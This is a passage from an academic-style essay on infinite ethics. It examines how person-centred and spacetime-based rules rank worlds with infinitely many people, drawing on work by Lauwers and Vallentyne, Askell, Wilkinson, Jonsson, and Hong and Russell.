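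A defender of anonymity must therefore reject Zero Independence. Someone who accepts the other three premises and Isomorphism must then hold the odd view that the trainer improves a team of beginners by giving every position one more unit, but does not improve the other team by doing the same.

Lauwers and Vallentyne defend Zero Independence by noting that additive theories always satisfy it in finite cases. If two worlds have the same people, we can rank them by adding up the differences, without calculating either world's total. That is true, but additive theories also satisfy anonymity in finite cases, so this defence can't show which of the two principles to keep.

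A better argument concerns the zero point of the scale. If someone has 10 in one world and 5 in another, moving that person's zero point up by 3 changes the numbers to 7 and 2 but leaves the difference at 5. Such changes don't affect the ranking under Zero Independence, but they can under Isomorphism. If we measure each position's talent from its starting level, the soccer team goes from all 0s to all 1s, and the two patterns no longer match. When value has no natural zero, choosing one is arbitrary, which counts heavily against a principle that depends on the choice. Many utilitarians do believe in a natural zero, however, such as the point at which a life is neither good nor bad. Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that even then only differences should matter to an additive theory, but this is close to what their opponents deny.

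They also argue that Isomorphism is implausible when every value stays the same under one matching of the locations and rises under another. But every value on the soccer team falls if we match each position after training with the position two places higher before training. The matching on which every value rises is special because it compares each position with itself. The argument therefore works only if it matters which location is which, and that is much easier to defend when the locations are people who gain or lose.

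Lauwers and Vallentyne acknowledge that one can consistently deny Zero Independence. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) take the opposing view in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* and base a utilitarian ranking on infinite anonymity.

### Adding up gains and losses

The four premises also lead to a simple rule for worlds with the same locations. Subtract V from U at each location, then add up the gains and the losses separately:

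| Total gains in U | Total losses in U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | U is better if the gains are greater, worse if the losses are greater, and equally good if they match |
| Infinite | Finite | U is better |
| Finite | Infinite | V is better |
| Infinite | Infinite | None |

In Lauwers and Vallentyne's terms, Differential Betterness is the part of the rule that identifies the better world, and Differential Indifference is the part that identifies ties. For example, 0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, ... ties with 1, 1, 1, 1, .... In the first world, the first person has 1 unit less than in the second, and the others together have 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 unit more, so the worlds are equally good, although both have infinite totals.

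The verdict for infinite gains and finite losses follows from the premises. Suppose four people each lose 2 units and infinitely many others each gain 1. By Zero Independence, we can compare a world containing only the gains with a world in which those four people have 2 units each and everyone else has 0. By Sum, the second world is as good as one in which sixteen of the gainers have 1/2 each and everyone else has 0. Every gainer has more in the world of gains than in this redistributed world, and the other four people have 0 in both, so the world of gains is better by Strong Pareto.

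Differential Betterness is equivalent to SBI1. If the total losses are finite and the total gains are greater, some finite set of people has gains that exceed the total losses, and adding more people to it can't eliminate the lead. If the total losses are infinite, adding enough people who lose can eliminate any lead. Lauwers and Vallentyne recommend replacing SBI1's "complex and arcane language" with the new formulation.

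They also prove that the whole rule, including ties, is equivalent to the catching-up criterion when every possible list has to agree. They see some support for their premises in different approaches leading to the same rule. I would not give this much weight, because requiring every list to agree and requiring a lead to survive every enlargement are both ways of ignoring order.

The rule cannot compare 1, 1, 1, 1, ... with 2, 0, 2, 0, ..., since infinitely many people gain a unit and infinitely many lose one. Some further principle might rank them, but Lauwers and Vallentyne think such pairs are incomparable if the locations have no natural order. To support this, they suggest a condition called Restricted Transfers: a better world remains better after any number of transfers, even infinitely many, from people above zero to people below zero, provided that no transfer takes anyone past zero.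 They say that adding this condition to the four premises leaves their rule as the only possible ranking.

*Maximal Social Welfare Relations* found that a characterisation of Lauwers and Vallentyne's rule in their paper is incorrect but repairable, and Restricted Transfers, as worded, does conflict with the rule. Suppose that in world A infinitely many people have 1 and infinitely many have −1, and that world B is the same except that one person has a unit less. A is better than B by Strong Pareto. Now pair each person at 1 in A with a person at −1 and transfer one unit within each pair, so that everyone has 0. Call this world C. Restricted Transfers implies that C is also better than B. But infinitely many people have a unit more in C than in B and infinitely many have a unit less, so by the rule C and B should be incomparable. Applying the transfers to the differences between two worlds,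 instead of to one of the worlds, removes the problem.

*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* also gives a stronger reason to accept the gaps. Besides Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, it assumes Quasi-Independence, which requires that if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are averaged with the same third world, person by person and in the same proportions. Among worlds that each contain only finitely many levels of utility, no ranking that satisfies all three conditions can compare a pair that Lauwers and Vallentyne's rule leaves unranked. If the only possible levels are 0 and 1, the first two conditions are enough. Quasi-Independence excludes some egalitarian views, but a utilitarian has little reason to object to it. The result does not extend to worlds with infinitely many levels of utility.

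### Saving five people or one

Many ordinary choices avoid double infinities because they affect only finitely many people. Wilkinson gives the example of a choice between saving one person from death and saving five others, in a universe where infinitely many other people have good lives either way. Count the rest of a person's life as 1 if they survive and 0 if they die now:

| | Person a | Persons b to f | Everyone else |
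|---|---|---|---|
| Save one | 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
| Save five | 0 | 1 each | 1 each |
| Difference | −1 | +1 each | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, so comparing totals gives no reason to save the five. Pareto gives none either, because person a is worse off if we save them. By Differential Betterness, saving the five is better, since the gains total 5 and the losses total 1. The infinitely many other people don't affect the calculation. Wilkinson notes that non-utilitarians need this verdict too, because anyone who thinks we should produce more good when no other moral considerations apply has the same difficulty with totals.

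Bostrom objects that rankings like Vallentyne and Kagan's don't measure how much better one world is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. In the rescue case, however, the differences between worlds do provide this measure. Suppose the attempt to save the five may fail, in which case all six people die. Compared with saving nobody, saving the one is worth 1 unit, and the attempt is worth 5 units multiplied by its chance of success. Standard expected-value reasoning therefore favours the attempt if that chance is above one in five. Bostrom's objection still applies when the gains are infinite, because the rule then ranks one world above the other but gives no finite amount to multiply by a probability.

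The calculation also assumes that the same people exist whichever rescue we choose. Lauwers and Vallentyne limited their rule to worlds with the same locations, but *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes a version for any two populations, which assigns a person 0 in any world where they do not exist. This version handles a rescue that leads to finitely many extra births. But if two endless futures have nobody in common and every life in both is worth at least 1 unit, every life in the first counts as a gain and every life in the second as a loss. Both totals are infinite, so the rule cannot rank the two futures, however much better the lives in one are.

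## How many infinite worlds can a person-centred view compare?

When a rule fails to rank two endless futures with nobody in common, we might blame the rule and look for a better one. Askell argues that for a great many pairs of worlds there is no better rule to find. In one of her examples, each of two worlds consists of infinitely many islands with four people on every island. In Clement the weather is good, and three people on each island are happy. In Stormy there are hurricanes and insects, and only one person on each island is happy. No one who lives in Clement also lives in Stormy. Clement seems obviously better, but on four assumptions it is neither better than Stormy, nor worse, nor equally good:

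- Pareto: Strong Pareto, with people as the locations.
- Transitivity: "at least as good as" carries over from one pair of worlds to the next, as Lauwers and Vallentyne also assumed.
- Qualitativeness: if two pairs of worlds are exactly alike except for which people play which parts, the same ranking holds in both pairs.
- The Permutation Principle: such copies always exist. However you reassign the parts in a pair of worlds, some pair of worlds matches the result.

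A person's part includes their utility, where and when they live, how they are related to others, and everything else about them except who they are.

### Four worlds in a circle

Suppose that w1 and w2 have nobody in common, and that each contains infinitely many people with utility 0 and infinitely many with utility 1. The people of w1 are divided into infinite groups A, B and C, and the people of w2 into infinite groups D, E and F, with the utilities in the table. Let w3 be a copy of w1, and w4 a copy of w2, except that each person in A swaps roles with someone in D, each in B with someone in E, and each in C with someone in F.

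| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| w2 | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w3 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |

Suppose that w1 is at least as good as w2. By Pareto, w2 is better than w3, because the people in E gain and nobody loses. By Qualitativeness, w3 is at least as good as w4, because w3 and w4 are copies of w1 and w2. By Pareto again, w4 is better than w1, because the people in B gain. Together, these rankings imply that w1 is better than itself, which is impossible. So w1 is not at least as good as w2.

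We can regroup the same people, splitting the 1s in w1 and the 0s in w2 instead. By the same argument, w2 is not at least as good as w1, so the two worlds are incomparable. If the worlds were finite and had the same number of people, the argument could work in one direction at most, because the groups that swap roles would have to be the same size.

Happy people are more densely packed in Clement than in Stormy, but this makes no difference, since people who trade parts also trade islands. This rules out the compromise of using Pareto wherever it applies and counting happy people island by island wherever it doesn't.

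Askell extends the result to worlds with more than two levels of utility. Suppose that two countably infinite populations have nobody in common. Their worlds are incomparable if both have the same lowest and highest levels of utility, with infinitely many people at each. It doesn't matter how many people are in between, or at what levels.

When both worlds contain the same people, trading parts is more complicated because it changes what a person has in both worlds at once. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* gives a short proof for a simple case. Let A and B now be infinite groups with no members in common. In world v everyone in A has 1 and everyone else has 0, and in world w everyone in B has 1 and everyone else has 0. If A and B trade parts, v becomes w and w becomes v, so neither can be better than the other. Suppose they are equally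 good, and let v′ be the same as v except that one member of A has 0 instead of 1. By Pareto, v′ is worse than v, so it is also worse than w. But B and the remaining members of A can trade parts too, which turns w into v′ and v′ into w, so w cannot be better than v′. This is a contradiction, so v and w are not equally good and must be incomparable.

Askell also covers pairs of worlds that share only some of their people. For some of these pairs, reassigning parts once does not produce a contradiction, so she repeats the same reassignment until the chain of worlds returns to the first world.

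Vallentyne and Kagan's rules do not compare pairs like Clement and Stormy, and a better rule might have done so. Askell's argument shows that anyone who does compare such a pair has to give up one of the four assumptions. The argument does not affect the choice between saving one person and saving five, where only finitely many people gain or lose.

### Could one of the other assumptions be false?

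Qualitativeness is weaker than the Isomorphism principle that Hamkins and Montero used against Pareto. Isomorphism ignores who lives in the two worlds, whereas Qualitativeness compares pairs of worlds and so takes account of whether the same people live in both. Qualitativeness therefore allows a world to be better than an exact lookalike in which some of the same people are worse off. To reject it, you would have to say that a ranking can depend on whether a certain president is Obama or somebody exactly like him. Even then, you would need a reason why the particular people in Clement make it the better world.

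The Permutation Principle is easier to doubt. If your parents are essential to who you are, Bill Clinton could not have been his own father's father, so some ways of reassigning people's roles describe impossible worlds. Askell replies that a ranking should also cover logically possible worlds, even if the nature of personal identity rules them out. She adds that otherwise two incomparable worlds of unrelated people could become comparable if some of those people were mother and child, which is hard to believe.

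### Adding up places instead of people

Wilkinson gives up Pareto over people. In his main example, infinitely many people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person die. Letting every fifth person die seems clearly better, but the four-world argument implies that the outcomes are incomparable.

Wilkinson thinks ordinary choices have the same structure. If you help someone across a busy road, you delay some drivers, and one of them may conceive a child that evening. The delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who in turn affects when other people conceive, and so on for ever. A rescue that seems to involve six people therefore changes the lives of infinitely many. He can accept incomparability in exotic cases, but wants a theory that gives a verdict in every decision somebody will actually face.

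Wilkinson's locations are positions in space and time. Any two actions open to you have the same past, so we can identify a future position by its distances from past events. The same positions then exist whichever action you choose, even if the people are all different. His first rule, SE1, compares two worlds by adding up the value each contains inside a ball that grows around a starting point in spacetime. One world is better if, from every starting point, its total stays higher once the ball is large enough. This is much like PMU*, with a growing ball in place of a growing stretch of time. SE1 favours letting every fifth person die, and an earlier rule of the same kind ranks Clement above Stormy.

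Such rules are called expansionist, and Askell objects to them with two more worlds of islands, Balmy and Blustery. Both contain the same three infinite groups of people:

| Group | Balmy | Blustery |
|---|---|---|
| X | happy | happy |
| Y | miserable | happy |
| Z | miserable | miserable |

In Balmy, three members of X live on each island with one member of Y or Z. In Blustery, three members of Z live on each island with one member of X or Y. Expansionist rules favour Balmy because it has three happy people per island instead of one. Yet nobody is better off in Balmy, and everyone in Y is worse off. Askell considers this a convincing refutation of these rules, since ethics concerns how people fare, not how happiness is arranged across spacetime.

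Wilkinson accepts that on his view it can be better not to benefit people, even when nobody else would lose. He replies that accepting Pareto over people is worse, because it leads to incomparability in everyday decisions, while the bad verdicts of his own view arise in unrealistic cases. His rule respects Pareto over people if only finitely many people change position between two worlds.

He answers Cain in the same way, but Cain's growing sphere also shows that the rule is partly arbitrary. To draw a ball in spacetime, we must decide how many feet count as a year. The radius of Cain's sphere grows by half a foot a year. If one foot counts as one year, the sphere fills only about 4 per cent of the relevant part of a very large ball, and SE1 favours the action under which everybody ends up suffering for ever. If one foot counts as one century, the sphere fills about 97 per cent, and SE1 favours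 the other action. The exchange rate therefore determines which action SE1 favours here, although Wilkinson points out that it makes no difference in his own test cases.

### Does the expansionist rule cover everyday choices?

SE1 fails to rank worlds in some everyday cases. Suppose a rescue is followed by an endless series of side effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. The difference between the running totals with and without the rescue is then a random walk. With probability 1, the difference keeps returning to zero no matter how many people the rescue saved, so neither world stays ahead.

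Wilkinson therefore proposes a second rule, SE2, which also takes into account how far ahead each world is and for how long. It uses a graph of both running totals against the radius of the ball. SE2 takes the area between the curves where the first world leads and subtracts the area where the second world leads. If the result grows towards infinity from every starting point, the first world is better. If it stays within fixed bounds, the worlds are equally good. For example, a family might move house and celebrate every future Christmas at the new address. SE1 can't compare moving with staying, but by SE2 they are equally good, as they should be.

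SE2 doesn't rank the outcomes of the rescue, which is the kind of decision for which Wilkinson gave up Pareto over people. Wilkinson argues that it does, because the chance that the net area lies within any fixed bounds shrinks to zero. But that chance also shrinks to zero if the area swings back and forth ever more widely, as it does in a random walk of this kind, and then the area doesn't tend to plus or minus infinity. Whatever the net area is after the first thousand side effects, the next million will usually contribute far more, and their contribution is almost as likely to be negative as positive. A longer stretch always follows, so the net area changes sign infinitely often with probability 1. The lives saved at the start don't prevent this, because their contribution to the area grows more slowly than the swings do. SE2 does still rank regular patterns, such as every second person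 against every fifth.

A richer number system does not remove the need for an order. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) adds up utilities with hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite numbers, so that 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is exactly twice 1 + 1 + 1 + .... For streams of utility over time, the comparisons that hold under every construction of the hyperreals are exactly those of PMU*. Ord does not see how to apply the method to a set of people without an order, and for an infinite space he needs a privileged starting point for the sum.

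### Whoever is born at a given time

Jonsson looks for a middle position between treating people and treating times as the locations of value. His locations are people described by their date of birth, such as "the person born at time t", whoever that turns out to be. The view counts whole lives, so it avoids Cain's objection to adding up by date. Dates of birth have a natural order, so the view can also rank 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, ... above 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, ....

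The view is most useful when our choices change who will exist. Jonsson adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a society can either conserve a natural resource or deplete it. With one person per period, the lifetime utilities are:

| Person born in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ... |
| Deplete | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |

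Jonsson assumes that the two futures have nobody in common, so Pareto over people does not apply. Counting nonexistence as 0 makes the gains and losses both infinite, and the theorem in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* implies that no ranking that satisfies its three conditions can then compare the two futures. With Jonsson's locations, the first two people each lose one unit from conservation and everyone later gains one, so conservation is better. Vallentyne and Kagan's SBI1 gives this verdict without any appeal to order.

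Jonsson relies on Parfit's No Difference View to justify treating different people as the same location. On this view, if you believed that the same people would exist whatever you chose, and then learned that your choice would change who exists, this should not change your moral reasoning.

Jonsson's view can still conflict with Pareto over people. Imagine infinitely many frozen embryos, e1, e2, e3, ..., and an island with room for one person at a time. Living conditions alternate between poor and good, so the utilities are 1, 2, 1, 2, .... If we thaw the embryos in numerical order, e1 gets 1. If we thaw them in the order e3, e1, e5, e2, e7, e4, ..., e1 gets 2 and everyone else gets the same as before. The second order is better by Pareto over people, but Jonsson ranks the two equally because whoever is born in each period gets the same utility either way.

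Jonsson replies that the order of thawing should not matter, and that defenders of Pareto cannot object to his treatment of order if their own principle makes it matter. This is not very convincing, because order matters to them only by determining who gets the good conditions, and e1 does gain a unit. Jonsson has a better defence if, as Parfit held, nobody could have been born at a very different time. The example is then impossible, and Pareto over people never conflicts with Jonsson's version. Askell would answer, as she does about parentage, that a ranking should cover such worlds anyway. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether impossible worlds can be evidence about how to rank possible ones.

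A more practical limitation is that Jonsson assumes one birth per period, on dates that our choices do not affect. He leaves to later work how to match people across worlds when a choice changes the number or dates of births.

### When nobody knows how things will turn out

Uncertainty creates another problem, even if every possible outcome is easy to rank. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, imagine a hotel whose guests form two infinite teams. Each team is divided into cohorts of 2 people, 16 people, 512 people, and so on, so that cohort n has 2 to the power n² people. The hotel can play either of two games, each of which involves tossing a coin until it lands heads.

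In the first game, a separate toss selects one team. If the first heads comes on toss n, everyone in cohort n of that team gets a cake. In the second game, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake if the first heads comes on toss n + 1, and nobody gets one if it comes on toss 1.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes in the first game | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
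| Cakes in the second game | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Each guest's chance of a cake is the same in both games. For someone in a first cohort, it is one in four. The games are therefore equally good under Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good prospects for each person. But the first game produces more cakes however the coin lands, so it is better under Statewise Dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is certain to turn out better. So the two principles contradict each other here.

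Only finitely many guests ever get a cake, and Differential Betterness ranks the outcomes, so the usual gaps in person-centred rankings don't explain this conflict. Hong and Russell prove that it arises for a wide range of theories, not just utilitarianism, including many that are averse to risk or value equality, provided that gains to some people can compensate for losses to others.

Someone who accepts Pareto for outcomes can still reject Ex Ante Pareto. But both principles are appealing because of the idea that what is good overall depends on what is good for each person. Anyone who abandons that idea for prospects has a weaker case for using it against Wilkinson.

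The alternative is to keep it and accept some partiality. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals, we must care about some of them more than others. In the hotel, for example, we could give the guests weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and count each cake by the weight of the person who gets it. The expected weighted total is then finite and the same in both games, so the first game can no longer be better on every sequence of tosses. But swapping two guests' utilities then changes the value of the outcome, which violates even finite anonymity, the form of impartiality that Vallentyne kept. The paper concludes that value must be fundamentally agent-relative, so that morality does not give everyone the same aim.
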